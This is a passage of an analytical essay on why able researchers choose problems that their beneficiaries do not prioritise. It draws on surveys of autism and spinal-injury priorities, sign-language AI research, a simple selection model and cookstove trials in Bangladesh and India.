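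The 56% overstates the gap because some of that money paid for research on cognition, which people wanted. Relatives, practitioners and researchers all put "How do autistic people think and learn?" among their top three questions. Biology, brain and cognition received 60 of the 106 awards, or 57%, which is close to its share of the money, so the high cost of laboratory science does not explain the imbalance.

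New Zealand's figures look even more lopsided, but they come from very few awards. Emerson, Pellicano and colleagues (2023), in *A portfolio analysis of autism research funding in Aotearoa New Zealand 2007–2021*, found that 67% of the funding went to biology and none to services or to issues across the lifespan. Funders made only 13 awards in that period, eight of them in biology, and made none in seven of the years. One biology grant of NZ$1.2 million accounted for almost a third of all the money, and without it biology's share would have been 51%. The study also left out projects that government agencies commissioned directly.

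Emerson and colleagues showed these figures to 450 people. Every group was dissatisfied on average, and the 11 researchers were the least satisfied. But the survey did not ask people to rank topics, so it measured their reaction to a chart rather than the full mismatch between what they wanted studied and what was being studied.

Emerson and colleagues also cite US figures that suggest a research portfolio can change fairly quickly. Biology and risk factors received 55% of US autism research funding in 2017 and 39% in 2019. Services still received only about 5%, although the committee that advises the US government on autism research had named them a priority.

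The surveys in Britain and New Zealand mixed autistic people with relatives and professionals. Cage, Crompton and colleagues (2024), in *What are the autism research priorities of autistic adults in Scotland?*, asked only autistic adults. A team of autistic and non-autistic researchers drew up 25 topics, and 225 people rated and ranked them. Mental health came first, then diagnosis, then services and support. The bottom three were genetics and biology (38%), treatments and interventions (61%), and the causes of autism (two-thirds), with the figures showing how many respondents put each topic among their three lowest priorities.

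This is strong evidence of what these 225 people did not want, and it fits the opposition to Spectrum 10K, a British study that set out to collect autistic people's DNA. But the label for the "treatments" topic named applied behaviour analysis, a form of behavioural training that several respondents objected to in their comments, so the topic's low rank may partly reflect dislike of that method. Respondents who put mental health among their top three topics most often wanted to know how services could meet autistic people's needs and which kinds of support help. Researchers would probably answer these questions by testing interventions.

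There was also some interest in biology. The average rating for genetics and biology was 3.2 out of 5. Sensory processing ranked ninth of the 25 topics, and the most common question about it concerned underlying mechanisms or causes. Respondents seem to have disliked research into the causes of autism more than research into how autistic people's bodies work.

It is also unclear how far the ranking holds for autistic people who did not take part. About 59% of the respondents had a degree. Only six completed the survey with a supporter's help, so Cage and colleagues say they probably missed the views of some people with learning disabilities, who might have ranked research on communication higher. A research agenda that matches what relatives want may not match what autistic adults want. In the earlier British survey, relatives rated research on treating the core symptoms of autism at 4.5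 out of 5, while autistic adults rated it at 3.8.

### Spinal cord injury

People with spinal cord injuries have different priorities for recovery depending on their injury. The standard reference is Kim Anderson's American survey, *Targeting recovery* (2004), which asked injured people which lost functions they most wanted back. *Functional recovery priorities and community rehabilitation service preferences* (Lam, Koljonen and colleagues, 2022) summarises the results. People with tetraplegia, whose injury affects the arms as well as the legs, most wanted to regain the use of their arms and hands, while people with paraplegia, who keep the use of their arms, gave the highest priority to sexual function. Both groups considered bladder and bowel function important. Neither group ranked walking first, though an outsider might have guessed they would.

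These priorities only partly hold in other countries. Lam and colleagues surveyed 74 injured people in Hong Kong. Hand function again came first for people with tetraplegia, but sexual function came last. People with paraplegia put bladder and bowel function first, and sexual function tied for last with hand function, which they had never lost. In an Indian survey that Lam and colleagues cite, most people with paraplegia put walking first. A laboratory that chose its problem from Anderson's list would be relying on what Americans wanted in the early 2000s.

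In the Japanese study *Gaps in recovery priorities*, Samejima, Miyashita and colleagues (2026) asked 103 people with spinal cord injuries to choose their top three from a list of 14 functions. They also asked 85 healthcare professionals what they assumed injured people would choose. The study shows what might go wrong if researchers consulted clinicians in place of patients. It does not show that researchers are working on the wrong functions, because it did not examine any research portfolio.

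The researchers calculated how often each group would have chosen a function if both had the same preferences, and how far the actual count differed from that. They expressed the difference in units of its expected random variation and treated anything beyond 1.96 as unlikely to be chance. Injured people chose bowel function (4.2) and bladder function (3.7) more often than professionals expected. Professionals overestimated the demand for blood pressure control (6.0), mental health (3.7) and hand function (3.5).

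Professionals chose hand function more often than injured people did, though it was still the most common choice among people with tetraplegia. The professionals seem to have been picturing a patient with tetraplegia, but almost half of the injured respondents had paraplegia.

They may also have been thinking of an earlier stage of recovery. About 87% of them worked in acute care or inpatient rehabilitation, where sudden drops in blood pressure often interrupt therapy. The injured respondents had lived with their injuries for 23 years on average, so both groups could be right about the patients they knew best. The sample is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers discarded more than half of the 219 responses from injured people, many for missing or duplicate rankings.

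### Does a mismatch show that researchers are working on the wrong things?

A mismatch between research agendas and beneficiaries' priorities can lead to waste, but a survey of priorities provides only part of the evidence needed to show that it has. Many writers on research priorities are quick to infer waste from a mismatch. *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom*, a 2024 synthesis of the partnerships' lists, argues that a mismatch can reduce the value of research because the people it is meant for are less likely to use or benefit from it.

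The main thing missing from a survey of patients' priorities is tractability, meaning how much progress additional work is likely to bring. Suppose patients value a solution to problem A at 10 and a solution to problem B at 4. Another £1 million would raise the chance of solving A by one percentage point and the chance of solving B by ten. The expected gain is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 for A and 4 × 0.10 = 0.4 for B, so the money does four times as much good when spent on B, even though patients care less about it. A good survey can estimate how much patients value each solution, but it provides almost no information about the chances of success, which researchers are usually better placed to judge.

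For the same reason, a topic's share of the money need not equal its share of the votes. Some questions are cheap to answer, and others may not be worth more money now, however much people want the answer.

The argument from tractability does not always favour the researchers. Further work on a heavily studied topic tends to bring smaller returns. After 550 drug studies for knee osteoarthritis and roughly 33 of physiotherapy, doctors would probably have learned more from another physiotherapy study than from another drug study. The British autism survey also weakens the argument, because the researchers, who should know what is feasible, gave priority to life skills and services too. They were rating importance, though, and research on services may be harder to do well than it sounds.

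Research on a topic that beneficiaries rank low may still lead to what they want. Parents of a child with cancer want a kinder treatment, and developing one may take years of work on cell biology that no parent would think to request. Surveys often put means and ends on the same list, so respondents weigh "genetics" against "better services" as though they wanted genetics for its own sake. Tallon and colleagues allowed for this in their letter, saying they were not "calling for an end to 'blue sky' research". They wanted patients' opinions on research that relates directly to patients and their experience of illness.

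But researchers can justify almost any portfolio by pointing to a possible future benefit, so that argument should count only when they can say roughly how their work would lead to something beneficiaries want. A laboratory testing cancer drugs can do this fairly easily, but it is harder for researchers studying the causes of autism, because many autistic adults do not want the prevention or treatment that the research might lead to. Better information about tractability would not settle that disagreement, because it is about the goal.

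The samples are another source of uncertainty, because most of these surveys recruited through charities, support groups and social media, and the people who reply to such appeals are probably better connected than those who don't. Pellicano and colleagues suggest that poorer families and ethnic minorities, who have less access to services, would want practical research even more strongly. That is plausible, but they could not check because their survey did not record income or ethnicity.

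Timing also matters, because a research portfolio reflects decisions made several years earlier, while a survey records what people want now. Crowe and colleagues accept that one cannot expect trials to reflect priorities that patients and clinicians were still drawing up at the time.

A charge of misdirection is most convincing when it doesn't depend on comparing large, uncertain benefits, and the case of the five unfunded questions in childhood cancer comes close to that. The median grant in the field was about £125,000, so one grant of that size for each question would have cost £625,000, or 0.6% of the total. Someone could think laboratory research on tumours is a good investment and still object to spending nothing on these questions. They would only have to believe that the least promising £625,000 of that research would have done less good than first studies of questions such as how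 children cope with a Hickman line or move to adult care.

Even this argument has limits, because better hospital food and longer visiting hours may need a hospital manager's decision more than research. Bish and colleagues also left out infrastructure grants and may have missed small charities. Any criticism would apply to the funders collectively rather than to individual researchers, since a cell biologist could not easily have studied visiting hours, but 30 funders with £113 million between them could have paid someone else to do so.

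## Why do able researchers choose problems their beneficiaries do not have?

Most of the people who chose the problems in these cases were skilled and meant well, and in British autism research the scientists largely shared everyone else's priorities. Incompetence and indifference therefore explain little. Sociologists of technology and science have described several other influences on problem selection, most of which are visible in sign-language AI (software that recognises, translates or generates signing). Its developers have moved from gloves to video but still hear many of the same complaints.

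### Designers who take themselves as the typical user

Designers have to imagine users they have not met, and the easiest person to imagine is oneself. Rommes, van Oost and Oudshoorn, in *Gender in the Design of the Digital City of Amsterdam*, call this the "I-methodology", in which innovators treat their own preferences and skills as representative of future users'. The idea goes back to sociologist Madeleine Akrich's chapter *User Representations* (1995).

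One example is De Digitale Stad (DDS, "the digital city"), an online community that opened in Amsterdam in January 1994. Its founders wanted everyone to have access. They gave away e-mail accounts, put public terminals around the city, including one in an old people's home, and replaced technical terms with names such as "post office" and "town hall". Thousands of people joined within a week, and about a third of users had little or no experience of computer networks. But when researchers surveyed the users that April, only 9% were women, and most were young and highly educated.

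The project proposal promised that "computer illiterates" could take part, but interviews with the founders show how the project moved away from that aim. They began with menu software that was fairly easy to use. Félipe Rodriguez, the main programmer, then added about six other packages, because the founders did not want to offer an "amputated" version of the Internet. The same key now did different things in different packages, and users had to learn by trial and error, as Rodriguez had learned and enjoyed doing. Joost Flint wrote the manual from his own experience of learning the system, and it promised only that the basics were easy "for anyone who has worked with a computer before". When the interviewer asked what users had wanted, Rodriguez laughed and said that the team had built the system "because we thought the Internet was important".

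Selling a product does not necessarily correct its designers' picture of the customers. AcaWiki's *Configuring the User as Everybody*, a summary of a 2004 paper by Oudshoorn, Rommes and Marcelle Stienstra, describes a second Dutch service, New Topia, which a manufacturer built for television sets connected to a phone line. It too was meant for "everyone", and its designers, mostly men, did little testing before launch. Its main users were young single men without computers.

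The 9% figure does not measure how much the designers' assumptions mattered. Men owned most of the computers in the Netherlands, so a service with a perfect interface might also have attracted few women. *Gendered User-Representations* (Rommes, 2000) reports that women found the first version of DDS more user-friendly than men did. This counts somewhat against the argument that the interface kept women out, but these women were already using DDS, so their opinion is weak evidence about those who stayed away. More generally, Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams want researchers who study technology and its users to link a series of studies, because many now rely on a single snapshot.

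Designing for oneself can work well when the designer resembles the users, and companies sometimes succeed without studying their users first-hand. Marleen Stikker, who led DDS, started the project because existing networks were full of "boys, mostly science students" and she wanted to attract people more like herself, from politics and the arts. That probably made DDS better for such people. But she had no particular interest in women's issues and did not set out to recruit women, so having a woman in charge did not lead the team to think more about female users.

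### Rewards from people who will not use the result

Once DDS had opened, its funders and political backers liked it for their own reasons. Rommes found that policymakers counted it a success in their documents because so many people used it, without asking which people. They now wanted it to show that Amsterdam was innovative, and the two government departments that paid for the next stage asked for an experiment with online discussions and a handbook on how to build a digital city. Neither request gave the designers a reason to make the system easier for beginners.

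The second version appeared within the year. Its new graphical interface required a 386 computer, a colour monitor and a fast modem, although the women using DDS generally had older equipment than the men. The designers kept a text version for people with older machines, which they themselves found annoying to navigate. Residents who wanted something changed had to program it themselves. The four who joined the design team were all male hackers. Other residents complained that they had to leave the interface to talk to each other, but their complaints had no effect on the design.

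Researchers face the same difficulty whenever the people who judge their work are not the people it is for, as happened with the prize-winning gloves. Peer reviewers can check that a method is new and beats the previous one on a standard test, and donors can count installations, but neither measure shows whether anyone still uses the result years later. A researcher who wants a career has good reason to choose problems on which their work will do well by these measures. The measures have some value, since a useful device usually has to work, but they are only loosely related to what beneficiaries gain.

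People with money and influence also decide which projects are judged at all. Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) argue in *Undone Science* that elites set the agendas of both public and private funders, so research tends to rest on the assumptions and interests of privileged groups. They call this only a tendency, because funders differ, elites disagree, and scientists can do some projects without outside money.

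### Undone science, and methods that favour some questions

Frickel and colleagues use the term "undone science" for research that social movements or civil society organisations think could bring broad benefits, but that funders and scientists leave unfunded, incomplete or ignored. David Hess, one of the co-authors, later wrote a book on the idea, *Undone Science*, which focuses on movements that try to change whole industries.

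The clearest example concerns air pollution. People who live beside refineries and chemical plants often suspect that the emissions make them ill. Louisiana sets limits for individual toxic chemicals as averages over eight hours or a year, and regulators who want a broad picture of air quality sample for 24 hours every sixth day. Residents have instead used cheap devices called "buckets" to sample the air for a few minutes during an accident or when a plant is burning off gas. The laboratory analysis is the same, but officials refuse to compare the results with the legal limits because those limits apply to averages over longer periods.

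Suppose a plant's flare raises benzene to 30 times its usual level for 15 minutes. A 24-hour sample would show only a 30% increase, and on five days out of six nobody would be taking one. The officials are correct that a few minutes of bad air do not show a breach of an annual average. But a scientist who wants to know whether short peaks harm people will find almost nothing in the official data, while one who studies long-term averages can start work at once. After residents of Norco, Louisiana, reported high readings, Shell Chemical began its own extensive monitoring programme, which also concentrated on long-term averages.

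Past investment can have a similar effect. In the 1990s Greenpeace and an advisory body to the US and Canadian governments proposed phasing out most industrial uses of chlorine, because so many chlorinated chemicals had turned out to be toxic and long-lasting. Regulators tested such chemicals one at a time, and with many thousands of chemicals and by-products, they could never finish. Frickel and colleagues call this kind of task "undoable science". The alternative was to develop processes without chlorine, but industry had spent decades developing chlorine chemistry, so that work had little money and few chemists. An official who had opposed the phase-out conceded that the world could live without chlorine, but thought it would not happen because "that is not our history".

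Research that a movement asks for may not help, and outside groups can also keep useful work from happening. For one of the studies that Frickel and colleagues draw on, interviewers asked 41 researchers at prestigious American universities what they avoided studying. Some alcohol researchers wanted to test whether alcoholics could learn to drink in moderation, but said such trials were taboo because Alcoholics Anonymous had so successfully defined treatment as lifelong abstinence. If moderation would have worked for some patients, the missing trials are also undone science, which a group made up of patients helped to cause.

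Beneficiaries may also decline to take a view on what should be studied. Another of these researchers interviewed women in a British breast cancer charity. Most saw their role as raising money, and many thought it improper to influence the science. One said, "I don't think laypeople can make a significant contribution to what we should study." If the charity had asked women like her to set its research agenda, they would probably have repeated its scientists' priorities, and research into environmental causes of breast cancer would have remained marginal.

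### How these influences shape sign-language AI

Five deaf and hard-of-hearing researchers looked for such influences in sign language AI by reviewing 101 papers from 2021 to 2023 on models that take signing as input (Desai, De Meulder and colleagues, 2024, *Systemic Biases in Sign Language AI Research*). They found that 64 of the papers were motivated mainly by communication barriers between deaf people and hearing society.

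Many deaf people read and write the language of the hearing people around them but lack access to its sound, so the two groups often share a language. Many of those papers assume they don't. A hearing researcher who does not sign can easily assume this, because they notice the barrier mainly as an inability to understand the deaf person. Desai and colleagues found only a few papers that studied signing as a language in its own right, for example by building models that label the component parts of signs.

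The count of 64 does not by itself show a mismatch. Desai and colleagues agree that communication barriers are central to deaf people's lives, and the introduction to a technical paper is often a conventional justification for work the researchers wanted to do anyway. The review also excluded models that generate signing, so it cannot show how much effort went into making hearing people's speech accessible to signers, which is closer to what deaf people told a journalist they wanted when asked about gloves.

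Sixty of the papers worked only with continuous signing, rather than single signs or fingerspelling, and 41 of these used at least one of three datasets that contain only interpreters, filmed for television and other media. This footage is convenient because broadcasters have already recorded a lot of it. Once earlier papers have reported results on a dataset, researchers who want to claim an improvement have to use it too.

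Most interpreters are hearing, and they sign under time pressure while following someone else's speech. Desai and colleagues cite research in which deaf viewers had trouble understanding interpreters in the same broadcasts that supply the data. A model could therefore score well on the standard test and still do badly with a deaf person signing at home. Deaf people might then have to sign more like television interpreters for the software to recognize their signing. Researchers had other options, since 16 of the 43 public datasets in the review used only deaf or hard-of-hearing signers, though some of these contain only single signs.

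Other shortcuts affect what the models can learn:

- About a third of the papers (34) used software that reduces a video to the positions of the signer's joints. Its developers had trained it on ordinary movements and gestures, and one proposal for simplifying its output drops the face altogether. That brings back in software the gloves' inability to record facial grammar.
- Half of the papers (51) relied on glosses, which are written words that stand for signs. One widely available dataset gives the same gloss, PRESENT, to the sign for a gift and the sign for the current time. A model could get full marks on it without being able to tell them apart.

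Desai and colleagues conclude that convenience and the preferences of hearing researchers are steering the field. The counts measure how concentrated the field is, but not why. Convenience can be a respectable reason, since shared datasets let researchers compare methods and a small team cannot film thousands of hours of natural signing. But Desai and colleagues point out that even if every project followed good practice, the field as a whole could still be heading in a direction most deaf people don't want. In their own experience, hearing colleagues often invite deaf researchers to join only after choosing the idea and forming the team, and sometimes only when the paper is nearly written.

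These papers are at least three years old, but the pattern seems to have persisted. *Deaf in AI* (De Meulder, 2025) describes SignGPT, an £8.45 million project to translate between English and British Sign Language. All of its principal investigators were hearing academics, and its data included interpreted broadcasts. *Cripping AI* (May 2026) still finds a "huge gap" in the use of deaf people's own ways of signing.

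### When other people pay for the mistake

The developers of a translation system for deaf people still have their publications if deaf people do not use it. If a hospital uses the system and it works badly, the patient suffers. Developers who are not harmed by an error have less reason to look for it, and may never hear about it.

De Meulder worries most that governments and institutions will treat an imperfect tool as a cheap replacement for interpreters. She sees a precedent in video remote interpreting, where the interpreter appears on a screen. Deaf people objected to its use in hospitals because the technology was unreliable and they were concerned about trust and privacy, but health care providers now consider it acceptable in some situations. A respondent to *Nothing about us without us*, the survey of deaf people in many countries, described a friend with cancer who was supposed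 to follow the screen while in extreme pain. De Meulder also mentions anecdotal reports from Europe that services direct young deaf adults who have used up their allotted interpreting hours to speech-to-text software.

Some deaf people would gladly take that trade. One told De Meulder that AI "might finally free us from this system", meaning the cost, logistics and loss of privacy that come with human interpreters. That person was highly educated and fluent in several signed and written languages. Deaf people who read less well, or who have no reliable access to the software, would lose more if interpreters disappeared. So a deaf researcher can also choose a problem where failure would mainly harm others. De Meulder, who is deaf herself, has found that developers now regularly justify building AI replacements for interpreters by citing an article she co-wrote on the limits of interpreting.

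Developers can limit the harm from a badly chosen problem by keeping their tools to settings where errors do little damage, though this does not improve the choice itself. Google introduced a sign-language model called SL2T in August 2026, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Google debuts SL2T, an AI model that's designed to understand sign language*. That month it also released a free tool that turns American Sign Language into text on its Android phones for uses such as web searches and messages. *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool 'Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication'* (Glenn, 2026) gives the restriction in its title. *Machine Translation for Sign Languages* (2026) suggests transport announcements and pre-recorded information videos as other low-risk uses, provided that deaf experts check the quality.

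### What deaf respondents asked for

The global survey gives a rough idea of what deaf people would choose. The survey team contacted more than 120 people and organisations in 35 countries and offered the questionnaire in ten written languages, but received only 42 responses, from 21 deaf, 12 hard-of-hearing and nine hearing people.

When respondents chose from a list of possible benefits, more than 80% of the deaf and hard-of-hearing groups picked greater availability of services, and a similar share picked more technology that works with sign language. Google's tool seems to fit the second wish. Translation between sign language and spoken or written language was less popular, at 57% of deaf, 50% of hard-of-hearing and 67% of hearing respondents. The survey paper interprets the higher hearing figure as a sign of the hearing world's excessive interest in translation, but the hearing group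 had only nine people, six of whom picked translation. If one of those six had answered differently, the hearing figure would have been 56%, just below the deaf one.

Respondents were clearer about who should be in charge. Among the deaf respondents, 81% worried about hearing people making money from the technology and 71% about how few deaf people lead or contribute to its development. Thirteen of the 21 said sign-language technology should go ahead and one said it should not. The remaining seven chose "other", which many respondents used to set conditions, above all that deaf people be involved or lead the work. In written comments, nine respondents brought up the shortage or cost of interpreters, and two stressed that technology should supplement human interpreters, not replace them. One feared that hearing people would make even less effort because they would think "there's an app for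 that".

This conditional support makes it hard to argue that sign-language AI as a whole addresses a problem deaf people do not have. It is weaker evidence about which projects they would pick, because the lists of concerns came from earlier research in the United States and the questionnaire asked about technology. Someone who mainly wanted more interpreters or more sign-language teaching had to say so in the comments. *Cripping AI* does suggest different priorities, including sign-language dictionaries and systems that help hearing people learn to sign.

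Deaf leadership may be hard to provide. Desai and colleagues note that there are too few deaf researchers to join every project, and that constant requests would distract them from their own work. They would prefer hearing researchers to hand over agenda-setting and take supporting roles, such as training deaf colleagues. They also warn that leadership could become token or go to the deaf people who already have the most influence, and they apply this warning to themselves because of their educational advantages.

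### A model of choosing a problem

A small model illustrates how much the choice of problem can matter, though none of its numbers are measurements. A researcher considers *n* problems and picks the one that looks most beneficial. The true benefits and the researcher's estimates both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), and the correlation between them is *r*. If *r* is 1, the estimates are perfect, and if *r* is 0, the researcher's choice is no better than a random one.

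Each true benefit then equals *r* times the estimate, plus an error that is unrelated to the estimate. Picking the highest estimate makes the first part large but leaves the error at zero on average. So:

expected true benefit of the pick = *r* × expected maximum of *n* draws

For 20 problems, the expected maximum is about 1.87. A researcher with *r* = 0.2 therefore gains 0.2 × 1.87 = 0.37 standard deviations over a random choice, and one with *r* = 0.6 gains 1.12.

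| Problems considered | Expected maximum | Benefit if *r* = 0.2 | Benefit if *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.37 | 1.12 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 | 1.94 |

Considering more problems is a poor substitute for judging them better. The researcher with *r* = 0.6 does better choosing from five candidates than the researcher with *r* = 0.2 does choosing from a thousand.

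The model also explains how inventors can be sincerely surprised when people reject their work. With *r* = 0.2 and 20 problems, the best-looking problem appears to be 1.87 standard deviations above average but delivers only 0.37 on average. About 35% of the time it is worse than the average problem, compared with about 10% when *r* is 0.6. Designers who treat themselves as the typical user have a low *r* if they differ from the beneficiaries, and so does anyone who picks problems to impress a jury or suit the available data. When other people bear the consequences, *r* may stay low for years because nobody tells the researcher about the mistake.

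Skill in execution determines only how much of a problem's potential benefit a researcher delivers, so even perfect execution achieves nothing if the problem is worth nothing to the beneficiaries. Suppose perfectly solved problems are worth 1 unit on average, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. With 20 candidates, the researcher with *r* = 0.2 picks a problem worth 1.37 units on average, and the one with *r* = 0.6 picks one worth 2.12. If the first delivers 90% of the possible benefit and the second only 60%, the first achieves 1.24 units and the second 1.27.

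In this model, consulting beneficiaries helps only if it raises *r* before the researcher chooses a problem. Asking them to test a prototype comes too late. Asking them earlier adds nothing if they repeat what experts have told them, as some of the breast cancer fundraisers might have done. Consultation is most useful when beneficiaries know things that researchers do not.

Suppose that true benefit depends equally on how much a solution matters to people and how tractable the problem is, and that these two factors are unrelated. Researchers can judge only tractability, and their judgements have a correlation of 0.5 with the truth. Beneficiaries can judge only how much a solution matters, equally well. Either group's judgements alone have a correlation of about 0.35 with true benefit, so handing the whole decision from one group to the other would gain nothing. Combining their judgements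 raises the correlation to 0.5, and the expected benefit of the top-rated problem among 20 candidates rises from 0.66 to 0.93 standard deviations above the average.

These calculations take the list of candidate problems as given. If engineers list problems that suit their equipment, the average value of those problems may be well below that of a list the beneficiaries would have written. If it is one standard deviation lower, even a researcher with *r* = 0.6 can expect only 1.12 − 1 = 0.12, less than the 0.37 that a researcher with *r* = 0.2 could expect from the beneficiaries' list.

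## Does rejection prove that the engineers chose the wrong problem?

Rejection does not prove that the engineers chose the wrong problem, because people also refuse solutions to problems they do have. As the selection model suggests, a researcher who judges problems badly will often disappoint the people the work is for. But a rejection has at least four possible explanations, and what would change people's minds is different for each.

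| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Wrong problem | People turn down even a free, working solution and put their money or effort into something else |
| Right problem, wrong device | People turn down this device but take up a different one for the same purpose |
| Good device, wrong price or wrong control | Uptake jumps when the price falls, or when the person who wants the device gets to decide |
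| Beneficiaries mistaken about their own interest | Uptake rises with information or experience, and those who accept the device end up better off |

Several of these can be true at once, and two people in the same household may have different reasons for refusing.

Cutting the price of a rejected product does not by itself show whether the price or the choice of problem was wrong. Suppose a stove costs 400 Bangladeshi taka. One family thinks it is worth 600 taka but has only 100. Another has plenty of cash but thinks it is worth only 100. Both would refuse the stove at 400 taka and buy it at 100. Offering credit would distinguish them, because only the first family would then buy it at 400.

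The claim that beneficiaries are mistaken needs the most evidence. Engineers can explain away any rejection by saying that people do not know what is good for them, so the claim is credible only if someone has shown that the device provides the benefits its engineers claim. Cleaner cookstoves are a useful case because researchers have tested all four explanations, at least in part.

### Cleaner cookstoves in Bangladesh

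Around 2010, half of the world's population still cooked with solid fuels such as wood, dung and crop waste. In rural Bangladesh, 98% did, mostly on clay stoves that households built themselves for free. The World Health Organization attributed nearly 50,000 deaths a year in the country to the smoke. More than 100 organisations had been developing and promoting cleaner stoves there since the early 1980s, with very little success.

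To find out why, Mobarak, Dwivedi and colleagues (2012), in *Low demand for nontraditional cookstove technologies*, compared stated preferences (what people say they want) with revealed preferences (what they choose when something is at stake). They measured stated preferences by surveying 2,397 rural women. Of these women, 94% said that indoor smoke was harmful, but most thought it less harmful than polluted water or spoiled food. Asked what they would value most in a new stove, 47% chose lower fuel costs, 21% shorter cooking time, 14% the ability to burn more kinds of fuel, and 9% less smoke.

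For the second, they offered real stoves to about 2,280 households in 42 villages, one type per village. The "efficiency" stove was meant to save fuel, and the "chimney" stove carried smoke out of the kitchen. The researchers chose at random which villages paid full price and which paid half. Staff took orders, then came back weeks or months later to deliver the stoves and collect payment.

| | Efficiency stove | Chimney stove |
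|---|---|---|
| Full price | 400 taka ($5.80) | 750 taka ($10.90) |
| Ordered at full price | 23% | 31% |
| Bought at full price | 5% | 2% |
| Ordered at half price | 49% | 35% |
| Bought at half price | 16% | 7% |

At full price, about four in five households that had ordered an efficiency stove refused it on delivery, as did more than nine in ten that had ordered a chimney stove. Most said they did not have the cash. Mobarak and colleagues find this plausible, partly because households refused at similar rates when the two stoves cost nearly the same (375 taka for a half-price chimney stove and 400 for a full-price efficiency stove). But a family that did not much want the stove might also have said it was short of money, to be polite to the person delivering it.

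Women also had a simpler reason to refuse the chimney stove, which didn't meet the need they had ranked first. In a field test with a standard amount of food, it burned an average of 950 g of wood, against 900 g for the traditional stove, and took a minute and a half longer. In tests that Miller and Mobarak (2013) describe in *Gender Differences in Preferences, Intra-Household Externalities, and the Low Demand*, the efficiency stove used 20–25% less fuel than a traditional stove but gave off as much smoke. The chimney stove cut the cook's own exposure to smoke by 47%. No stove on offer gave women both cheaper cooking and cleaner air.

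### Who in the household wanted the stove

Miller and Mobarak ran a companion experiment with 799 households in 16 other villages. This time people could choose either stove or neither. Staff made the offer to the husband in some households and to the wife in others, out of earshot of the spouse. Both stoves were free in half the villages. In the other half, the efficiency stove cost 50 taka and the chimney stove cost 250.

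| | Ordered a stove | Took it on delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Free, offered to husband | 94% | 69% |
| Free, offered to wife | 100% | 70% |
| Small price, offered to husband | 72% | 26% |
| Small price, offered to wife | 69% | 29% |

When the stoves were free, every wife ordered one, and wives were somewhat more likely than husbands to pick the chimney stove (87% of orders against 81%). Once there was a price, the difference disappeared. Miller and Mobarak conclude that women wanted the stoves more than men did but lacked the authority to spend money on them. Consistent with this, wives asked to pay were less likely to order a chimney stove if they were more than ten years younger than their husbands, and more likely to if they had more education than their husbands.

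The conclusion is probably right, but it explains only a small part of the low demand. J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, reports in its summary *Demand for Nontraditional Cookstoves in Bangladesh* that about four months passed between order and delivery. By then couples had had time to talk, and demand hardly depended on which spouse had received the offer. Charging a small price greatly reduced demand among both husbands and wives.

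The experiments also give reason to doubt the survey. Only 9% of women had said they valued smoke reduction most, yet when husbands and wives could choose between the two stoves, 82% of those who ordered one picked the chimney stove, which reduced smoke. The health message that staff gave before the offer may have influenced them, and they may have noticed that the chimney stove was more expensive. Still, almost 90% of those who chose it gave less smoke as a reason. Perhaps women wanted cleaner air but had more pressing uses for money. In that case the survey and the choices are both accurate, because the survey asked what women valued most, while the choice was only between two stoves.

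The two experiments together give a rough breakdown of the refusals. Out of 100 households, about 30 did not take a stove even when it was free, about 42 more refused at a small price, and nearly all of the rest refused at full price. The comparison is loose because the full-price households were in different villages and had no choice of stove.

The first 30 had reasons that suggest the device was wrong. In focus groups before the experiment, people worried that the new stoves could not burn all the fuels they had and would change the taste of food. The next 42 are harder to explain. At subsidised prices, the chimney stove cost about 4% of an average household's monthly income, which could be a real obstacle. The efficiency stove cost less than 1%, so a family that badly wanted to save fuel could probably have found the money.

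There is also some evidence that the engineers chose the wrong problem, at least from a donor's point of view. The national survey asked women to choose between cash and various goods, and stoves ranked last on a list that included doctors, schools, roads, electricity and safe water. The questions were hypothetical, and Mobarak and colleagues trust the answers only for the ranking. They have good reason to be cautious, because 96% of women told the same survey that they would like to receive an improved stove.

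### What happened when people got a stove for free

Households that accept a stove may not use it regularly. In *Up in Smoke*, Hanna, Duflo and Greenstone followed households in India for four years after a large randomised trial of a common stove that had performed well in the laboratory. People inhaled less smoke at first, but this effect had disappeared by the second year. Health did not improve, and fuel use did not fall. Households used the stoves irregularly, did not maintain them, and used them less over time.

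Hanna and colleagues infer that people placed a low value on the stoves. That seems right, but it does not explain why. A stove is worse if it needs frequent repair, and Miller and Mobarak cite the same trial as evidence that such stoves do not last. People may have stopped using their stoves because they did not care about smoke, or because the stoves no longer reduced it much.

A trial of a better stove distinguishes between these possibilities. The Household Air Pollution Intervention Network (HAPIN) trial enrolled 3,200 pregnant women in India, Guatemala, Peru and Rwanda. Half received a stove that burned liquefied petroleum gas, with free fuel until the baby's first birthday. The other half kept cooking mainly with wood, dung or crop waste. *Liquefied petroleum gas or biomass cooking and severe infant pneumonia* (McCollum, McCracken and colleagues, 2024) reports that the households with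 gas lit their old stoves on a median of 0.4% of monitored days. Their infants' exposure to fine particles was 24 micrograms per cubic metre, compared with 66 in the other group.

So people who ignore an improved wood stove will give up wood almost entirely for free gas. This was partly because the trial's staff brought new cylinders, repaired stoves, and visited households to encourage them to use gas when a temperature sensor showed that they had lit their old stoves. But other evidence also suggests that people like gas. In a survey in rural Senegal, *Traditional cooking practices and preferences for stove features among women*, nearly everyone cooked on a traditional stove, but women wanted that type least and gas most. *Evaluation of Behavior Change Communication Campaigns to Promote Modern Cookstove Purchase* found that 62% of respondents in Bangladesh wanted to use gas more often,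 and that expense was the most common obstacle.

The cost of gas matters even to people who are used to it. Arias (2024) examined fuel use among HAPIN households in three of the countries one and two years after the free supply ended, in *Liquefied Petroleum Gas Fuel Trends After the Household Air Pollution Intervention Network*. Gas use had fallen considerably, and better-off households were more likely to have kept it up. Free stoves alone do not solve this. Ghana's government distributes them in rural areas, but Carrión, Prah and colleagues (2021) note in *Enhancing LPG Adoption in Ghana (ELAG)* that evaluations found little sustained use.

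Together, the trials make "wrong problem" a poor explanation for why cleaner cookstoves failed. Many people want a cleaner and easier way to cook. Engineers kept offering them cheap wood-burning stoves little better than the ones they had, while the stove people wanted ran on fuel they could not afford.

### The health benefits that did not appear

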